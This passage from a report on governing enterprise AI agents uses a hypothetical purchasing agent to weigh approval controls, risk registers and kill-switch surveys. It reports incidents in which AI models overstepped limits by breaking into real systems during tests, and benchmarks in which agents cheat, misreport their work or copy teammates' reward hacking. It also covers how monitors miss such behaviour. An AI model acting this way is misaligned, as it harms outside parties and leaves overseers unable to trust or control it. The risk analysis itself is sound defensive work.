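GovTech thus prepared the controls for each new ability before allowing it, but it reports no error rate or other threshold it had to meet before the second phase. It also loosened one control after seeing it in use. To reduce the burden of approving commands, it let developers choose a sandbox built into their operating system, where the agent can run some commands without asking. Replacing human approval with a sandbox for these commands is reasonable as long as the sandbox reliably contains the agent.

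Tencent gives its engineers the most discretion. Its coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files freely but by default needs approval to edit them, run commands or fetch web pages. Users and organisations can relax or tighten these settings for each project. Tencent suggests looser settings for a prototype with no production credentials and stricter ones for a project that can reach live systems or secrets. When the agent proposes a complicated command, it explains the command and any side effects in plain language so that the engineer knows what they are approving.

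By default, approval to edit files lasts for one session, but approval to run a command can be permanent for that project or command. This seems backwards, since a command can change or delete files too. Tencent partly compensates by requiring fresh approval when a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, though this depends on how well its monitoring detects such commands.

None of these four agents makes payments, so the closest match to the purchasing agent is a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling for the total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The purchasing company could adopt the monthly renewal,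 because its daily cap of $20,000 stays in force until someone remembers to reconsider it, whereas Terminal 3's director must set the ceiling each month. Terminal 3 sells the technology it describes and, like the other organisations, does not report its losses before or after introducing the controls.

### Fitting agents into reviews a company already has

MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, offers the clearest example of extending an existing programme. It sorts its agents into five levels of agency, based on factors such as permissions, human oversight and access to data. Agents at the lower levels get a light review. Those in the middle go through the company's established AI impact assessment, and the team responsible for its overall IT architecture may also review those higher up. MSD needed something new only for agents at the highest levels, which have to wait for software that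 enforces policy while they run. It was still building that software when it wrote its account.

MSD also restricts agents bundled with vendors' products, which by default may work only inside their own vendor's software. Under such a rule, an agent in a company's accounting package could match invoices but could not open the email system to look for new ones. The rule suits a company that buys more software than it can assess, because it doesn't require a risk score for each vendor's agent. However, the company loses some of the benefit of agents that work across systems.

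These accounts are good evidence that integration is feasible. Organisations as different as a bank and a drug company have brought agents under reviews they already ran, and have applied the same recommendation, human approval, at very different points. The accounts cannot show that a company with less money or fewer specialists would manage it as easily.

### A toolkit from security officers

More than 30 chief information security officers (CISOs) met weekly in the first part of 2026 to discuss how enterprises could adopt agents safely, according to *CISOs Build Practical Playbook for Governing Agentic AI* (Damore, 2026). They met through the CyberRisk Collaborative, a membership group for security executives run by CyberRisk Alliance, which published the resulting *Agentic AI Executive Reporting Toolkit* (2026) in July. CyberRisk Alliance also owns the news site that published Damore's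 article.

The toolkit sets out a plan for the first 90 days.

| Days | Main steps |
|---|---|
| 1–30 | Form a governance team, list current uses of AI, define risk tiers, draft a policy, choose candidates for pilots |
| 31–60 | Settle the review process, set rules for logs, identity and access, train staff by role, begin controlled pilots |
| 61–90 | Review the pilots, approve the first production uses, add agents to security monitoring, rehearse an incident |

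Listing current uses first makes sense, because the company cannot rate agents it does not know about. So does settling the rules on logs and identity before the pilots begin. The last month is more doubtful, because the toolkit's numbered steps put approval for production before the rehearsal. A cautious company would rehearse first, since the exercise may reveal that nobody can stop the agent.

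The plan partly extends an existing programme and partly builds a new one. It assigns monitoring to the existing security operations centre, but the new charter, governance team and policy could easily grow into a separate programme. The plan has no step for entering agents in the enterprise risk register. The purchasing company could add this step before the pilots, so that each agent has a recorded owner and risk tolerance from its first day.

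CyberRisk Alliance also lists eight questions that executives should be able to answer, such as where the company uses agents, which uses carry the most risk, who owns those risks and whether the company is ready to respond. Most of the answers for the purchasing agent are already in its register entry. But the list doesn't cover how much risk the board is willing to accept. The last question, on the investment needed to "scale safely", is based on the assumption that the company will use more agents, so a board should also ask which agents the company would be better off without.

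### Dividing responsibility between teams

The toolkit recommends that CISOs treat agents as identities, each with an owner, permissions, logs and accountability. It also recommends giving business teams a clear path to safe experiments instead of vague restrictions. It does not divide the duties among security, risk and business teams. Its more detailed templates, including an inventory tracker and a framework for kill switches, are available only to subscribers.

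The IMDA framework includes a case study from PwC Singapore, which built a system of three agents to draft sections of internal reports. PwC gave separate duties to the use case owner, the technology risk team, the developers and the people who use the drafts. The table applies that division to the purchasing agent and adds the security team's duties from IMDA's general advice.

| Duty | Who holds it | For the purchasing agent |
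|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the use is appropriate and answer for it | Use case owner | Head of purchasing |
| Assess risks and advise on controls | Technology risk team | Risk manager |
| Build the agent, monitor it and manage changes of model | Developers | IT department |
| Set baseline safeguards and test them by attacking the agent | Security team | Security team |
| Check the agent's work before anyone relies on it | Users and specialists | Buyers who approve payments |

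Someone in the business is accountable for the agent, and the risk team advises without taking over that responsibility. This fits enterprise risk management well, because the head of purchasing already owns the register entry. It leaves a gap, however, when an agent that takes actions has to be stopped outside working hours. PwC's agents only write drafts, so little happens if nobody is there to switch them off. The purchasing company should also name someone who may suspend the agent at any hour without first reaching the head of purchasing. The head of purchasing could then decide when to restart it.

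### Two large surveys

Case studies cannot show how common such arrangements are. The main surveys are McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) and a poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists. *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) contains the full results of the ISACA poll.

| | McKinsey | ISACA |
|---|---|---|
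| Respondents | About 500 organisations, through people responsible for or expert in AI governance, risk or investment | More than 3,400 individuals in audit, governance, security, privacy and related work |
| Date | December 2025 to January 2026 | February 2026 for the European part; full results in May |
| Subject | Responsible AI, with a separate score for agents | AI systems in general |
| Form of the results | Maturity levels from one to four | Answers to single questions, such as how quickly the organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident |
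| Sponsor's interest | Sells consulting | Sells AI training and credentials |

In McKinsey's survey, only about a third of organisations reached level three or higher on governance, and only about a third did so on agent controls. The average across all dimensions was 2.3, up from 2.0 a year earlier. McKinsey added the dimension for agents in 2026, so the two averages may not be fully comparable.

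A maturity level combines many facts into one number. An organisation could reach level two with a thorough policy but no way to stop an agent, or with a reliable stop function but no policy. A Deloitte survey has the same problem. It found that about 80% of organisations lacked mature governance for agents, but its definition of maturity combines limits on the agent's decisions, real-time monitoring and audit trails, so readers cannot tell from that figure which of these are missing.

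### Having a policy, having an inventory and being able to stop an agent

Suppose the purchasing company's policy lets an owner suspend any agent. If nobody has listed the agent in the foreign branch, the security team will not know whom to call when that agent starts paying forged invoices. Even if the agent is listed, the team may lack the access to shut it down. The company needs the policy, the list and the access, and surveys that cover them separately report very different results for each.

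Policies are the easiest part of AI governance to put in place. In the ISACA poll, 38% of respondents reported a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% in 2025. Another 30% reported a limited policy and 25% reported none. ISACA presents these figures as shares of organisations, but it polled individuals, some of whom may work for the same employer. An AI policy may also cover little more than what information staff can enter into a chatbot.

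Inventories are harder to judge, because a company cannot count the agents it has missed. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* reports a survey by the security company Cequence in which 53% of respondents had an automated, central inventory process, 18% kept a manual one and 28.2% had only partial visibility. Cequence concludes that 47% cannot reliably list all their agents. That figure counts every manual inventory as unreliable, although a spreadsheet may be adequate for a company with five agents. An automated inventory can also be incomplete if it scans only known systems.

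Other surveys suggest that organisations overestimate how well they can see their agents. A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found that 82% of enterprises had unknown agents in their environments. The association's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), commissioned by Token Security, says that most enterprises report strong visibility of their agents even though unapproved AI is widespread. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 300 security executives, found that fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were, what they could access or what they were authorised to do.

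The Cloud Security Alliance warns that many old agents keep their permissions and credentials long after anyone needs them, and Cequence found that organisations had indefinitely paused or abandoned 30% of their pilots. An inventory should therefore record each agent's owner and planned end date.

The ability to stop a system is the least common of the three. In its March preview of the poll, ISACA (2026) reported that 56% of respondents did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32% believed it would take no more than an hour, and 7% said longer. Among the 681 European respondents, 59% did not know and 21% thought they could do it within half an hour (ISACA, 2026). "Do not know" is an ambiguous answer, since an auditor may not have met the engineer who can halt the system, but the lack of knowledge among people in these jobs still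 matters in a real incident.

The confident answers also deserve some doubt. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12% of respondents had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. Since 32% expected to halt a system within an hour, at least 20% of all respondents expected this without such a process. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Adoption Outpaces Safety Policies, Leaving Organizations Exposed to Cyber Risk* puts the share with any documented shutdown or override process at 20%. Kiteworks' *AI Agent Governance Gap Confirmed by Three 2026 Surveys*, which covers 459 organisations, also finds that kill switches are among the least deployed controls for agents.

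An hour may be too long. If the purchasing agent paid a forged $10,000 invoice every five minutes, the company would lose $120,000 in an hour. Without the daily cap, someone would have to notice and stop the agent within ten minutes of the first payment to keep the loss to $20,000. The company could use this kind of calculation to set its halt time and enter it in the register as a tolerance. It should then test the halt time by suspending the agent without warning on an ordinary working day and timing how long payments take to stop.

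Okta, Kiteworks, Cequence and Token Security all sell security products, and reports of a large gap in agent governance help to sell them. ISACA also has an interest in reporting such a gap, though a weaker one. These interests don't make the figures false, and the surveys broadly agree with one another. But a company should treat the figures as rough indications and should not combine them into a single estimate, because each sponsor asked different people different questions.

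### Reported maturity and actual harm

McKinsey's figures come closest to linking governance with results. Organisations that gave responsible AI a clear owner, such as a dedicated governance role or an internal audit and ethics team, had an average maturity score of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those without one. This is only weak evidence for naming an owner. Most people count clear ownership as part of mature governance, so the comparison may be partly circular. McKinsey also finds that organisations spending $25 million or more on responsible AI are more mature and gain more from AI, but large, well-run companies can afford such budgets and might have done well anyway.

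In McKinsey's survey, about 8% of organisations reported an AI-related incident, which would be around 40 organisations and is much the same share as the year before. Nearly 60% of respondents who had experienced an incident rated the response as satisfactory or worse. McKinsey treats this as a sign of weak preparation, even though some of those respondents were satisfied. The Cloud Security Alliance describes incidents with agents as common. The two surveys may count different events. Organisations with better monitoring will also find more incidents, so a low number of reports can mean good controls or poor detection.

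None of these surveys or case studies compared losses in similar organisations with and without a control, or in the same organisation before and after adopting it, so they cannot show that a control reduces harm. The purchasing company could run a small test by adding a new invoice check to 25 of its 50 agents and comparing the two halves after six months. At the register's rate of one fraud per agent every ten years, it should expect 25 × 10% × ½ = 1.25 frauds among the agents without the check. If the check halved the rate, it should expect about 0.6 among the other 25. With so few frauds, random variation could easily hide a real benefit or create the appearance of one.

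## What incidents and tests show

Because its own trial would be too small, the purchasing company also has to learn from other organisations' accidents and from laboratory tests.

### Four security tests that reached real systems

In September 2026, the AI developer Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to find secret information on a fictional company's machine. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected. Anthropic had also set no limits on where the models could look. The models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products, because the tests measure what a model can do without them.

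The same contractor had built all four tests. Anthropic's earlier account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), identifies the contractor as Irregular and attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Irregular specialises in this work, so a company should check even an expert contractor's environment.

| Model | What happened | Ordinary control that could have contained it | What was specific to an agent |
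|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Network isolation | Explained away signs that the systems were real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, and took its data | Network isolation; a check of the contractor's scenario for real names | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
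| Internal research model | Searched about 9,000 outside systems and broke into one company's application | Network isolation; an alert on unusual outgoing traffic | Decided it was on a replica of the whole internet, but stopped when it realised its mistake |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems when it could not abort its task | Network isolation; a working way to end the task | Carried on after failing to stop |

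Anthropic believes that network isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Change management, the practice of recording and approving changes to a system, would have helped only if a later change had opened the connection, but Anthropic describes a misunderstanding. Testing the connection before each run therefore looks more reliable, because it finds the fault regardless of who caused it.

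Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense". It now asks its testing partners to verify before every evaluation that the test environment is isolated, confirm that the task has a solution, state what is out of bounds and monitor each run as it happens. The purchasing company could do something similar when a contractor builds a practice environment with invented suppliers. Before each test, an engineer should try to reach the real bank from inside the environment and confirm that the attempt fails.

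In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an opinion article from the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that long-established security fundamentals still decide the outcome in such cases. This fits the six agencies' argument for handling agents within existing security frameworks. But isolation does not prevent every incident. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers deliberately gave it internet access.

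The purchasing agent also needs outside access to read quotations and pay invoices. Since the company cannot isolate the agent, it should route all of the agent's connections through a gateway like AAGATE's.

### What ordinary controls did not cover

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures. By September it had concluded that the models' behaviour was also misaligned. It identified biased reasoning, in which a model disregarded or misread evidence that its surroundings were real, and recklessness, in which a model was willing to cause harm to finish its task. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal the actions, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task.

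The Mythos 5 incident concerned Anthropic most. Its researchers showed the outputs from that run, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified evidence of real systems in only about 1% of its actions. When the researchers replayed parts of the run with stronger evidence, the model wrote more often that the systems might be real but acted much as before. It gave up its original route for publishing the package only when the researchers added an explicit statement that the model had reached a live system on the public internet.

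An agent that explains away its doubts will not stop to ask a person, which weakens the official guidance's recommendation that agents do so when a situation is uncertain. The purchasing company could instead use software that stops the agent after detecting particular facts, such as a new supplier or an account number that doesn't match the approved list.

Written limits also became less effective within a few turns. Anthropic replayed the run with a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the model took three turns in between. These replays began in the middle of an attack, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, so the figures can't be used to predict how often a purchasing agent would ignore an instruction. The results still support IMDA's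 preference for technical limits over written ones.

The incidents went unnoticed for months. The earliest happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August, after its first search of about 141,000 test runs had missed it. The other incidents affected three organisations. Anthropic had reached two of them by the end of July, and neither had detected the intrusion.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the party that caused an incident may hold the records of it, and may not review them unless something outside prompts it to. A company buying an agent should therefore require the vendor to keep logs, review them and report incidents promptly. The company also needs to decide which events in its own logs will alert a person, because if nobody reads the logs, they can only be used to explain a loss afterwards.

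### An intrusion through a supplier's software

In October 2026, AI agents entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). The agents belonged to Cathedral, a security startup, which said they had found paths into sales, human resources and IT systems (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

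AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed limited access. Anthropic said Cathedral had reached meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and internal messages, but not source code, customers' conversations or model weights (the files that make up a trained model). It said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day. It also said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

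Both companies had a reputation to protect or build, so neither account is neutral. But they agree that outsiders reached confidential data through another company's product, which is the point that matters most to a risk manager. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, so it had not been neglecting its own defences.

Ordinary supplier risk management covers most of this problem. The purchasing company would list every outside product connected to its systems, limit the data each one can reach, and agree with each supplier on who must report and fix flaws. The risk rating should count harm both to the company and to employees whose pay details leak.

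AI agents may attack faster than people, though this one case does not show that they do, because there is no comparable figure for human testers. A yearly supplier questionnaire is little help against an intrusion that takes 12 hours, so the company should be able to disconnect any outside product within an hour or two, and should practise doing it.

### From cheating rates to the risk register

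Tests can show how often something goes wrong, which incidents rarely do. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up shared storage. The agent deleted a file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

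A purchasing agent could cheat in a similar way. If company policy requires three quotations and only two suppliers reply, the agent might invent the third.

The table shows results for five models across the 25 scenarios. The last column applies an invented likelihood scale to a single run: 2 for a rate below 1%, 3 for 1% to 10%, 4 for 10% to 50%, and 5 for above 50%.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Per 1,000 comparable runs | Likelihood score |
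|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 41 | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 80 | 3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 509 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 628 | 5 |

Suppose the purchasing agent handles 1,000 comparable orders a year, buyers catch 90% of the cases where it cheats, and each case they miss costs $200. With GPT-6.2 Astra, the agent would cheat on 8 orders, for an expected loss of 8 × 10% × $200 = $160 a year. With Gemini 3.8 Flash and the same controls, it would cheat on 628, for an expected loss of 628 × 10% × $200 = $12,560. Buyers would also have to deal with about 565 caught cases a year instead of 7.

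A smaller change could also move a risk across a threshold. If this risk had an impact score of 3, it would fall below GovTech's moderate threshold with GPT-6.2 Astra but meet it with Claude Fable 5.2. The company should score likelihood for a single run, as here, because over 1,000 runs at least one case of cheating is almost certain even at a rate of 0.8%. A score for the whole year would therefore be 5 for every model and hide the difference between them.

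The smaller differences are uncertain, however. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. If each scenario had one variant, that would be 125 runs, and a single cheating run would give a rate of 0.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Chance might explain the gap between 4.1% and 8.0%, but not the far wider gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

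A low cheating rate is also weak evidence about other risks. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting prompt injection from hidden instructions. For an agent that reads invoices from strangers, that resistance may matter more than a low cheating rate. The company should list the two risks separately in its risk register, since the best model may differ between them.

### Reassessing an agent when its model changes

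Models from one developer can differ almost as much as models from rivals. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. An upgrade from a familiar vendor therefore still warrants a reassessment, which may justify looser or stricter controls.

The purchasing company could handle a change of model in four steps:

1. Require the vendor to give notice before it replaces the model, and to keep the old one available for a time.
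2. Run both models on the same past orders in a sealed environment. Include some that the agent cannot complete honestly, such as an order that needs three quotations when only two suppliers exist.
3. Score likelihood and impact again, and ask the risk owner to accept the new residual risk in writing.
4. Start the new model with a lower payment limit, and raise it as the records accumulate.

The impact score needs checking even if the cheating rate stays the same. The Decoder reports that UK AISI warned more capable models could find ways to cheat that are harder to detect and more harmful.

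The test in step 2 needs enough orders to catch occasional cheating. A model that cheats on 4.1% of orders would get through 25 test orders without cheating about 35% of the time (0.959²⁵ ≈ 0.35). With 100 orders, the chance falls below 2%. If the vendor changes the model without notice, the company could treat the agent as new and require approval for every payment until the test is complete.

### Why test rates do not transfer directly

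Anthropic's incidents show how much the rate of harmful behaviour depends on the situation. Its July review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. In Anthropic's later simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The review covered many runs in which the model probably had no occasion to attack anyone, while the simulation was designed to provoke the behaviour, so neither gives the rate to expect from a purchasing agent.

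Instructions also affect how often models cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on security tasks and found that strict rules against cheating reduced it by about three-quarters overall but increased it in four models. A company's own instructions could therefore raise or lower the rate.

Other agents can have an even larger effect. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated with an empty team record. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated.

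For a company whose fifty agents share notes, this makes it more likely that many of them will fail together. If one agent invents a quotation, others may read about it and do the same, so the company should remove the example from the shared notes as well as reject the order. A test of one agent working alone would miss this risk.

Researchers count only the cheating they detect, so UK AISI treats its estimates as lower bounds. NIST similarly cautions that its cheating figures reflect what its review tool found and are not an absolute claim about any model. The company can use published rates to choose which models to try and which need closer attention, but it should base its likelihood scores on its own tasks, tools and instructions.

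### How much weight monitoring can carry

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), UK AISI reported in December that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows. A company should therefore rely less on monitoring and more on limits that still work when a monitor misses something.

Anthropic found one such weakness when it tested its monitors on the incidents. A monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

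The company could allow for this by calculating the residual risk with and without monitoring. Suppose it expects monitoring to halve the 10% annual chance of a successful fraud. The daily cap limits the loss to $20,000, so the residual risk is $1,000 a year if the monitor works and $2,000 if it doesn't. If only the lower figure were within its tolerance, the company would be relying on a control that may be getting weaker, and it should lower the cap.

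### Where the evidence supports or contradicts official guidance

An incident can prove that a failure is possible and show which controls were missing. It seldom shows how likely the failure is, because nobody knows how many similar tasks went well. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 user reports of agents misbehaving, and an AI classifier rated 3.4% of them severe. The 3.4% is a share of unverified reports, not of all agent tasks, and people are probably more likely to report a deleted database than a small mistake. The company could search the list for risks missing from its register, but should not use it to score them.

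Tests measure how often failures occur and allow fair comparisons between models, but only in situations their designers thought of. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks did not warn of misalignment this severe, partly because it had never tested a security exercise that gave mixed signals about what was real and could not be solved within its scope. This supports the official advice to deploy agents gradually and keep monitoring them after launch, since good test results still leave much unknown.

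The evidence also supports least privilege, isolation and technical limits. In Anthropic's four incidents, better isolation would have helped whether or not the model reasoned well. The results from Vaid add to doubts about the six agencies' reliance on agreement among agents when the stakes are moderate. The experiments did not cover approvals, but agents that copy one another's cheating are unlikely to judge one another's requests independently.

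The agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks needs a clearer definition of risk. Anthropic's exercises could have been rated low-risk because every intended target was fictional, but the models could reach real companies. Similarly, if a purchasing agent is only meant to compare quotations but its login also lets it make payments, the company should rate it as an agent that can make payments.
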